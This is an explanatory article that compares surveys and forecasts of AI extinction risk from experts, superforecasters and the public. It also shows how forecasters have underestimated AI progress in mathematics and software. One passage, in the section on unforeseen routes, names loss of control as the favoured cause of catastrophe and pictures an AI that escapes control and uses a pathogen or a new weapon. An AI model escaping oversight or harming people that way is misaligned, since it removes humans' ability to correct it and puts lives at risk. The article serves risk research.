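| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026 | Audience at Harvard | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Between 40% and 60% |
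| Grace and colleagues, autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June–October 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June–October 2022 | AI experts and superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |

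In 2022 the experts' median probability of extinction was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was less than a fifth. If the experts' ratio still held in 2026, the 10% that experts gave for a catastrophe after rapid progress would correspond to about 2.5% for extinction. The conversion is rough because the 2022 and 2026 panels had different members.

The way people are asked to answer can affect their estimates even more than the event they are estimating. In a separate test by the tournament's organisers, members of the public who answered in percentages typically gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Others, who saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X", typically gave about 1 in 15 million. Both figures are poor evidence about the real risk because they come from people with no training in forecasting.

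### How well they forecast AI progress

Nobody can check these extinction forecasts yet, but many of the same people also forecast AI progress, and some of those forecasts have already proved wrong. In 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI did both within about three years.

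Later forecasts were closer but still underestimated how fast AI would progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than a year after that report. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

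In April 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

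These mistakes are a reason to give more weight to the experts' answers for rapid progress than to those for slow progress. They also suggest that AI could gain the power to attempt something dangerous sooner than forecasters expected, which would raise the near-term value of a. They are weaker evidence about L and u, because these surprises were all in mathematics and software, where an AI can check its work easily. The tournament's organisers found no clear link between a person's accuracy on its short-term questions and their estimate of extinction risk, so the results don't show whether the worried forecasters or the calm ones are right.

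### Does any estimate isolate unforeseen routes?

None of these surveys asked for the chance that AI causes extinction by a route nobody has described. Kauk came fairly close by asking the models to name the most likely cause, but offered only four options, with no "other": malicious use, competitive pressure, failures in organisations and loss of control. Loss of control made up 88% of the answers, but it doesn't specify how extinction would happen, since an AI that escaped control could use a familiar pathogen or something completely new.

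AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* lists a survey that asked researchers which existential catastrophe scenarios they found most likely. Including an "other" option in such a survey would be more informative than omitting it, but respondents would also choose it for well-known scenarios the organisers had left out.

The 2022 tournament asked about extinction from any cause as well as from particular ones, so its results give a crude estimate of the risk from all other causes. The experts' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%. Subtracting their medians for AI (3%), engineered pathogens (1%) and nuclear war (about 0.5%) leaves about 1.5 percentage points. The superforecasters' total was 1%, and the same subtraction leaves about half a percentage point, which is more than they gave to AI.

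Medians from different questions don't have to add up, so part of that remainder may be an artifact of the subtraction. The rest includes known dangers that the tournament didn't ask about separately, and it leaves out any unforeseen weapon that forecasters had already counted under AI. A future survey could avoid most of these problems by asking people to estimate the chance that AI causes extinction, and then what share of that chance they assign to routes not yet described in print.
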